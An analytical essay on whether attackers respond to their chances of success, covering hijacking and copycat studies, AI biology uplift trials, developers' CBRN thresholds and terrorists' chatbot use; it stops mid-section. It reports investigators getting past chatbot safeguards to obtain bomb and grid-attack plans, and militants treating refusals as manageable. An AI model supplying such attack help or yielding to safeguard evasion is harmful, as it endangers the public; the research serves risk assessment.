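*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 hijacking attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. It measured the number of days between attempts and estimated how new security policies and recent successes changed the rate of new attempts. It counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and were not immediately arrested or killed. A separate analysis estimated how the same policies changed a hijacker's chance of success.

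| Policy | Flights | Chance of success | Rate of new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba makes hijacking a crime (October 1970) | Diverted to Cuba | 86% to 50% | Down 34% |
| Tighter passenger screening (January 1972) | From US airports | No significant change | Roughly doubled for a time |
| Metal detectors, police at checkpoints and a US–Cuba agreement (early 1973) | From US airports | 30% to 5% | Down 80% |
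| The same measures | Diverted to Cuba | 90% to 43% | Down 62% |

The changes in the last column follow from the coefficients that Dugan and colleagues report. Where the chance of success fell, attempts fell roughly in proportion. The screening rules of 1972 reduced neither the chance that a hijacking would succeed nor the number of attempts from American airports. The temporary rise may have had another cause. In November 1971 a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and escaped by parachute, and a rash of similar hijackings followed.

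This pattern looks like good evidence that hijackers respond to their chances of success, but it could have other causes. Dugan and colleagues had no data on what hijackers believed. Cuba's law and its agreement with the United States made punishment more likely, which raises $C$ as well as lowering $p$. The three measures of early 1973 came within weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. The count also includes only people who got past airport security, so someone caught with a gun at a metal detector would not appear as an attempt. Part of the 80% fall could therefore come from security stopping people who were as confident as ever.

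Imitation is a better test, because one hijacker's success can encourage others without any change in security. Dugan and colleagues summarise a 1986 study by Robert Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Each successful hijacking by someone who wanted transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, typically about two months later, while each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two. Failed hijackings and hijackings abroad led to no further attempts. With two further attempts per success, ransom hijackings would keep increasing as long as more than half of them succeeded.

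Dugan and colleagues looked for the same effect worldwide and found that new attempts came sooner after several successes close together. The effect is statistically significant but small. If their formula measures time in years, as it appears to, three successes within a month would raise the rate of new attempts by 2 or 3%, and three within three days by about a quarter.

They also conclude that clusters of attempts encouraged more hijackings only when the attempts succeeded, though this is doubtful. According to the paper's text, new attempts became less likely when the last two had come close together, but the coefficient in its table has the opposite sign. If the table is right, hijackings came in waves whether or not they succeeded, which publicity alone could explain. The main evidence that success matters more than publicity would then be Holden's study, which covers one country over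 five years.

#### Did it hold for terrorists?

Most of these hijackers wanted money or a trip to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues classed 123 of the hijackings as terrorism and found that neither the new policies nor recent successes had a statistically significant effect on the rate of these attempts.

There are too few cases to conclude that terrorists don't care how likely they are to succeed. After the measures of early 1973, attempts fell by an estimated 47% among terrorists and 63% among everyone else, and chance could easily account for the difference. The true change for terrorists could be anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise.

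The policies also had no detectable effect on how often terrorists' hijackings succeeded, so a terrorist who judged the odds correctly would have had little reason to stop. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where metal detectors were introduced first. The definition of success also fits terrorism poorly, because it counts hijackers as failures if they win worldwide attention for their cause and are then arrested. Dugan and colleagues point out that even the 9/11 hijackings would count as unsuccessful.

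### Switching to other attacks

Terrorists who gave up hijacking may have turned to other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tracks several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings roughly one for one.

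This is the best evidence that terrorists, not just ordinary criminals, respond to the difficulty of an attack. They seem to have kept their aims but changed their methods. In the decision rule, the metal detectors lowered $pV - C$ for hijacking below $A$, the value of their next best option.

It is less certain how complete the switch was. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, which pooled five studies. Better airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant change in the total. But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are far from independent. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, examined groups that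 had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced and found a more mixed pattern. They stress that switching is not inevitable, and that security measures often reduce crimes they weren't aimed at. The research in general is thin. The 2006 review found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy.

The same reasoning works in reverse, so making a mass-casualty weapon seem easier could draw some terrorists away from bombs. Deaths could then rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The hijacking data don't test this, though, because groups that lost one familiar method turned to others that they or their allies had already used successfully. Taking up a weapon that no private group has ever made work on a large scale is a much bigger step.

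### Copycats

In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, on sale around Chicago. Seven people died, and nobody has been convicted of the murders. According to Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of 270 suspected cases of product tampering in the following month. Frightened customers had inflated the number, and the FDA judged only 36 cases definitely real. None of the copycats had killed anyone by then, although one victim needed emergency surgery.

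WTKR's *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (2018) lists three later fatal cases. One person died in New York in 1986. In the same year, a woman poisoned a painkiller that killed her husband and a stranger, and in 1991 a man trying to kill his wife killed two strangers instead. At least two of these three killers wanted to kill a particular person, and they had probably learned from the Tylenol case how to make a murder look random. They copied the original killer's method but apparently had a different aim, though the original killer's aim is unknown.

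Logan (1993), in *Product Tampering Crime*, counts at least 14 deaths from cyanide in tampered products over about a decade. That probably includes the original seven, in which case all the later poisoners together killed about as many people as the first. Hoaxes were far more common. In 1986 the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 cases of tampering or hoaxes, and Lance (1988), in *Product Tampering*, writes that people who threatened to tamper with a product rarely did so. Evidently, a famous attack can prompt many people to exploit the fear it causes but only a few to kill.

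Driving a vehicle into a crowd is another method that was easy for decades before it became common. The Mineta Transportation Institute counted 184 such attacks from 1970 to 2019 and found that they became more frequent and more lethal after 2014. Other counts use broader definitions and are higher. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) describes a wave of attacks that autumn, which killed 12 people and wounded 67.

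A lack of skill can't explain the long delay in either case. Violent people may not have thought of these methods. The decision rule assumes that a person has a particular attack in mind, and someone who has never considered it has no $p$ to raise. Or people may have thought of these methods but doubted that they would kill many people, attract attention or allow an escape. The first big attack would have removed that doubt.

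According to the Mineta Transportation Institute, jihadists have urged their followers to use vehicles as weapons since 2010, so the idea had circulated for several years before vehicle attacks increased. This suggests that seeing the method work mattered more than hearing about it. But the Islamic State also rose to prominence in 2014, which increased the number of people looking for a way to attack.

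Propaganda can't be the whole explanation, because the jihadists' enemies adopted the method too. In 2017 a man drove a van into Muslims near a mosque in Finsbury Park, London, and a white supremacist drove a car into protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia. *‘I did my bit’* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) treats vehicle attacks as acts of imitation. According to a summary from Miller's university, Kent, Miller and Hayward attribute the spread to news coverage and online networks at least as much as to terrorist propaganda or better security at prominent targets.

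Vehicle attacks did not stay common after Nice showed that the method works, which suggests that such proof is not all that matters to attackers. The attacks killed more than 60 people in each of 2017 and 2018, but only 19 in the first nine months of 2019. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Vehicle Ramming Attacks Fall in 2019* (2019) reports that researchers could not tell whether countermeasures or a passing fashion explained the drop. The attacks later returned, and Jenkins and Butterworth's *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025) counts 27 worldwide in the seven months to May 2025. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* says that attacks with many casualties have "seemingly" set off surges of imitation. These waves fit Amodei's suggestion that styles of murder come and go like fads. They also suggest that a recent, famous success motivates attackers more than an older one,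 even if both prove that the method works.

We can't learn much from either method about weapons that are hard to make. Someone who saw news of the truck attack in Nice could copy it within days, before the impulse faded. Copying a biological attack would take months of work, and imitators who act on impulse are poorly suited to that. This may be one reason Aum's subway attack didn't set off a comparable wave of imitations.

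### Doubts inside al-Qaeda

Two episodes from al-Qaeda give some idea of what attackers were thinking, which statistics on attacks can't show. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to the group's military chief, Mohammed Atef. A Wall Street Journal reporter later obtained the memo on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

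If the memo is accurate, Western warnings led al-Qaeda to consider the weapons and suggested that the chance of success was high and the cost low. The group was confident enough to start an anthrax project, but the project did not produce a weapon.

Zawahiri was trying to win support for a project, though, which gave him a reason to stress how much the enemy feared these weapons. He can't have meant unconventional weapons in general, since al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium about five years earlier. Warnings also don't always encourage people. In Bleek's account, similar warnings eventually made Asahara suspicious, although unlike Zawahiri he had already tried the weapons by then.

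The second episode concerns the 9/11 attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission, the US government's official inquiry, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first proposed hijacking ten aircraft. Al-Qaeda's leaders were sceptical of the plan's scale and complexity. Bin Laden was not convinced that it was practical, but by the spring of 1999 he had approved a smaller version. This is an example of people who wanted the result but held back because they doubted they could achieve it, and who went ahead once the plan looked more manageable. Al-Qaeda's two deadly embassy bombings in East Africa in August 1998 may also have made its leaders more confident. The evidence for what they thought comes largely from Mohammed, under CIA interrogation that included torture, so the details may be wrong.

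In both episodes, a small group of leaders made the decision, discussing their options over months or years. Such leaders have time to respond to new information about their chances of success, and the authority to commit money and staff when they do.

### COVID-19 as a test

If would-be attackers held back because they didn't realize how much harm a disease could do, COVID-19 should have changed their minds. It killed more than a million people in the United States alone. It also forced most of the crew of an American aircraft carrier to evacuate, which showed that a disease could disable a powerful military target.

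In a study of COVID-19, the Combating Terrorism Center expected the pandemic to have little effect on bioterrorism overall. It predicted that interest would rise among groups that want drastic change to the whole world, such as apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists and those on the extreme right who want society to collapse. It expected groups with narrower aims to be more likely to avoid contagious weapons. The Center also suggested that the effect on apocalyptic groups might take decades to appear, because there are few such groups and even fewer are capable.

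In a 2022 study for RAND, John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna looked for signs of new interest from the Islamic State and al-Qaeda and found little. This fits the forecast of a small overall effect but counts slightly against one part of it, since the Combating Terrorism Center had listed some Islamist extremist groups among those the pandemic might encourage. The study doesn't test the predictions about cults or radical environmentalists. Two years is a short time, and a group that had started a project would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

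The result is sometimes a useful reply to people who think that any vivid reminder of biological weapons will inspire terrorists, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that confidence matters. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic can do, but not that a small group could start one deliberately, so a group that thought the task was beyond it in 2019 had little reason to think otherwise in 2021. For the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the pandemic may even have lowered $V$, because it killed Muslims too. A successful attack with a contagious disease by a private group would be a better test.

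### Whose decisions would change?

The link between expected success and attempts looks strongest for people who want a quick personal gain, such as hijackers seeking money or transport. Organised terrorists also respond to their chances of success, mostly by changing their methods. The evidence is weakest for lone actors who want mass death, some of whom may get what they want even if their attack fails.

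Even people who do respond won't necessarily respond to a small change. The decision rule can be rearranged to say that a person tries when

$$p > \frac{C + A}{V}$$

so more confidence makes a difference only to people whose threshold, on the right-hand side, lies between their old estimate and their new one. Suppose a man would start work on a biological weapon if he thought he had a one in five chance. Raising his estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 is a tenfold increase, and he still stays at home. Raising it from 15% to 25% is a much smaller proportional change, and he starts.

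Hijackers heading for Cuba had between about a 40% and 90% chance of success. Many potential hijackers probably needed odds somewhere in that range before they would try, which would explain why the number of attempts changed so much. Most people considering a biological weapon presumably start with a far lower estimate of their chances, and nobody has studied how the number of attempts responds when success is so unlikely. Attempts might barely increase until the odds look reasonable, and then increase a lot. Righetti's assumption that attempts would double is plausible, but we can't tell from the hijacking and copycat studies whether it is too high or too low.

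## What has AI been shown to do for an attacker's skill?

AI could make people more confident of success without making them better at the task, so their skill needs separate evidence. The best evidence about laboratory skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

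### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the volunteers to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

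The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled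 analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For a tripling, the chance would have been about 75%. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

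Part of the trouble was that the models often suggested the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals when volunteers had to choose them, though they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

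These details complicate the argument about tacit knowledge. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard, because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a colleague, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and the AI group was held back partly by bad advice, which newer models may not give.

The trial also gives a rough idea of how many people could do such work without AI. Righetti, one of its senior authors, had assumed that 1% of people with science or engineering degrees could make a virus. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and most of the volunteers were science or engineering students. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately, so the share who could have managed the whole project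 on their own is probably far lower.

### Better answers on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI and some without. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper says novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds.

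The non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, and they are designed to require practical experience as well as book learning. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. That result alarmed many people, but the test measured what a model knew, not what a novice could do with the model's help.

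Zhang and colleagues studied the second question. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5%, still higher than the 25.3% novices scored with AI.

The comparison with experts slightly favours the novices, because the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Only ten of the 57 novices took the written tests, and some participants had experience evaluating AI models, which most attackers would lack. On most tests, the best models scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so a more skilful or more trusting user could have gained more.

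AI did not improve novices' scores in one exercise, a long virology design problem for which the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the novices didn't have to search for the paper. If so, AI helped in the other tests partly by finding the right information. But the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, so its results are weak evidence for any conclusion.

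Hong and Zhang used models of the same generation, so newer AI can't explain why their results differ. One likely reason is the need for manual skill in the laboratory. Another is that a laboratory project, unlike a test question, can fail weeks later because of a mistake that a novice had no way to recognise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also concludes that AI has mainly helped with digital work.

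That division may not last. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. According to an analysis they cite, tacit-knowledge barriers are overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through making a dangerous virus. Accurate guidance would remove one cause of failure in Hong's trial, though novices might not be able to follow it. The models in that trial are now well over a year old.

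### Planning an attack

An attacker also has to choose a target, buy materials, avoid the police and deliver the weapon. Researchers have tested whether AI helps with these tasks by asking people to write plans, which experts then score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial and summarises earlier ones.

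| Trial | Participants | Effect of adding AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people in 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people in each group | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Material gain for radiological plans only |

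The first two trials are now dated, since RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI used GPT-4. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) relied on trials of that generation to conclude that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. Anthropic's trial came out a month before that paper, and its result contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. However, Anthropic's trial had so few participants that one or two unusually good plans could have made a large difference to the result.

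Most of the researchers behind Gupta and colleagues' study work at Amazon, which was testing a model before release. One co-author, Gary Ackerman, studies terrorism. The researchers asked participants to imagine being a particular attacker, usually a man acting alone with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants had six hours to write a plan with or without AI, and some who had worked without it later used it to revise their plans. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones had involved AI.

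Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and added filters, and in a second test the gain no longer met the standard. Because the standard is strict, AI could still have helped where the gains fell short of it. People who revised chemical plans with AI, for example, improved some of the practical arrangements but not the science.

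The experts also disagreed about how likely the AI-assisted biological plans were to cause the intended casualties. On average, scientific specialists put the chance at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and policing put it at 19.6%. The scientists' figure is probably the better guide, because the plans depend on difficult biology. But both groups were guessing, since nobody could carry out the plans to check.

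In November 2026, Reflection AI published a smaller trial of novices planning with its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial found no material or statistically significant gain, and it included no laboratory work. The result matters because anyone can download Beam and run it without a company monitoring its use. However, a small trial could easily miss a moderate gain, as Hong's much larger trial shows.

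The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether chatbots could help plan more ordinary attacks. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), its investigators used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026, randomly assigning two to a plan for a homemade bomb and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Within 12 hours, the investigators had bypassed the safeguards and obtained plans they judged feasible. They checked the information through research and surveillance and consulted a bomb squad commander. The four companies told the GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

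The test is good evidence that the chatbots could supply useful plans and that their safeguards could fail. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried to write the same plans without AI. The investigators also ran each chatbot only once. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as users interested in shootings, stabbings and other violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Such a test mainly measures whether a chatbot will help, and much less whether its help makes anyone more capable.

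None of these GAO scenarios involved a CBRN weapon, so it is uncertain how similar help would affect attacks with mass-casualty weapons. Easier bombings could draw people away from harder projects, but some of the same help would be useful for any attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that experts understand the operational side of biological weapons less well than the laboratory side. Transformer suggests that better logistical advice might have made Aum's sarin attack deadlier.

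### Where developers place their models

AI companies decide how to protect a model without waiting for large trials. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

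In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called the judgement about the higher threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements made before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

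In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. The same month, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the abilities the lower threshold describes but fell short of the higher one, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's tests and agreed with the judgement, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The company offers Fable to everyone, with strong biology safeguards, and Mythos to biomedical and security organisations it has vetted.

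These judgements rely heavily on human opinion. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic based its conclusion about novel weapons mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model's answers did not show good strategic judgement, contain expert-level ideas or reliably recognise gaps in its knowledge. These criteria are reasonable, but other testers might judge the same answers differently.

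OpenAI also distinguishes between helping novices with known threats and helping experts create new ones. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Google had experts try to obtain help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro. According to Transformer, in that exercise and a similar one at Anthropic, the models sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. OpenAI and Google have released more capable models since then, so these descriptions probably understate what their current models can do.

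Anthropic considers its models able to help a near-novice make a weapon, although Hong's trial found no significant benefit. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic is judging newer models. Another is that missing a real danger would do far more harm than adding unneeded protections, so a company can sensibly add them well before it has proof. A company's judgment that a model has reached a threshold is therefore weaker evidence of real uplift than a successful trial would be.

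### How volunteers differ from attackers

Hong and colleagues paid their volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the programme, trained them in safety, and gave them a legal place to work. An attacker would have to find premises and materials, hide the project, and keep going without wages. The trial's success rates are therefore probably higher than a lone novice would achieve.

Other differences point the opposite way. The volunteers could work only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might spend years on a project, pay for a course or recruit a friend. Gupta and colleagues recognised a similar problem in their own trial and told the experts not to mark plans down for brevity, because a real attacker could spend weeks or months on a plan.

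The trials also exclude many of the people who most worry biosecurity experts. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a relevant degree, reasoning that experts can already plan such attacks and that safety policies are about newly capable people. But Anthropic reported blocking scientists in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

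Most importantly, the organisers of these trials decided what the participants would attempt. Gupta and colleagues supplied the motive, in a one-page profile of the imaginary attacker's life and grievances. They also chose the weapon and the target, so participants could not switch from a biological plan to a bomb.

Hong's trial provides a little evidence about willingness. A larger share of the AI group started the tasks, perhaps because AI makes a daunting project easier to begin. Task order could also explain the difference, because volunteers had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so better results on the first task alone would have led more people to start the second. AI made no visible difference to persistence, since 64 people in each group attended at least 35 sessions. However, both groups were paid, which gave them a reason to keep coming whether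 or not they thought they would succeed.

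## What have violent groups and lone plotters used AI for?

Violent groups and lone plotters choose what to attempt, unlike the volunteers in an uplift trial, so their use of AI is better evidence of what attackers want. In the cases researchers know about, they have mostly wanted help with familiar weapons.

### Inside Boko Haram

The most detailed account concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. One of its two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of the movement for the July 2026 study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

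HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises former members' accounts. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists visited ISWAP's camps to teach selected commanders to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, helped to set up accounts and gave advice afterwards. A rival faction also received training, through different contacts. Both factions created AI units, which paid for subscriptions to several chatbots, asked them questions and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but former members described the refusals as manageable.

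Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up to a commander or the AI unit. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that leaders restricted access to keep oversight. The restrictions seem to have kept AI from weakening their control. A movement whose followers live in cities and own smartphones would find it much harder to restrict access this way.

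Members consulted AI before, during and after operations. They asked it to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, improve bombs and explain what had gone wrong in an attack. One said the group's explosions had become bigger as a result. Another said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that AI had helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

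The group could have learned that lesson from losing 60 men, without a chatbot. Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's results or claim that AI enabled any attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The foreign trainers may also have known about bombs and tactics, and a fighter could easily credit the laptop with something he learned from the trainer who brought it.

Juelich's evidence is also limited because the 57 interviews were with just 27 people, all describing the same conflict from memory. People who have left a violent group may exaggerate its abilities or play down their own part. But former members of two rival factions with different trainers described similar arrangements, so they are unlikely to have invented the whole story.

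The evidence is also older than the interviews themselves. Juelich held them in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026). But ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although some of the training they described was apparently later. Most of what they remember must therefore concern the models of 2023 and 2024. The study probably understates what AI could do for such a group today, and it may overstate how easily the group could get past the leading companies' current safeguards.

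#### Enthusiasm and its costs

The former members thought highly of AI. One told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" but that AI "gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Whether or not he is right, a bomb-maker who believes this expects a better chance of success (a higher $p$ in the decision rule) and a smaller chance of blowing himself up (a lower $C$).

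He could be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. The chatbot is not necessarily to blame, since the idea came from the film and the commanders may have cared little about their men's lives. Still, the number of deaths suggests that the commanders kept trusting the method well after it started to fail. Controlled studies, which the next section covers, are a better test of whether AI makes people overconfident.

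Juelich judges that Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional. It is less clear what the former members said about mass-casualty weapons. HSToday reports that some expressed openness to such weapons. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, Juelich writes that some said the group "had previously considered" them. It is easy to express openness in an interview. But if the group did consider such weapons, it apparently didn't pursue them, and it would be very useful to know why. A better chatbot could revive the idea if leaders dropped it because nobody could do the work, but would make little difference if they dropped it because they live among the people the weapon would harm.

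Boko Haram has killed large numbers of people without such weapons. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* attributes 92 attacks and 384 deaths to ISWAP in 2025. Even a modest improvement in ordinary attacks could lead to many more deaths.

### Plots in Europe and North America

Plotters in Europe and North America more often act alone or in very small groups, without trainers or an AI unit. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026) analyses twelve violent plots in these regions in which generative AI had a practical role, not counting its use for propaganda. The researchers, who work at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, also give the number since the beginning of 2025 as "at least eleven". The first example is a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested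 in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the planning, but have released few details.

Twelve is small compared with the number of terrorist attacks. The European Union alone had 45 in 2025, mostly by lone actors or small cells, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2026). But twelve is a minimum, because the police don't always search suspects' chatbot conversations or publish what they find.

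Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) uses their own database to describe what plotters wanted from AI. Some used it to learn about topics such as explosives or how to avoid detection. Some discussed their plans with a chatbot to improve them, and others generated images of their planned attack. Such images probably add little to a plotter's skill, but they could make the attack feel more real and more achievable.

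Two attacks from 2025 show how AI's role can vary. In January, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives and tactics. In May, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, the attacker had allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan. AI may have helped the Finnish attacker turn a grievance into a plan, but it probably didn't supply a missing skill, because nobody needs technical advice to use a knife.

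Organised cells have also used chatbots. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online. It shows that the cell wanted help, but not that the help mattered, since jihadist groups were making bombs long before chatbots existed.

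According to the German broadcaster DW, Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 AI models with more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% of the requests produced usable information. It is therefore plausible that some plotters got real help, though an ordinary web search might have turned up the same information.

Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise in AI-assisted plots during 2025. Some rise was inevitable, because chatbots have become an ordinary way to look things up. If 40% of adults asked chatbots practical questions, about 40% of plotters would too, even if AI had never caused or improved a plot. Better evidence that AI creates plots would be an increase in the total number of plots that other causes can't explain, or cases of plotters who had no plan until a chatbot encouraged them.

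### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and set it off. The explosion killed him, injured other people, and destroyed the clinic's building.

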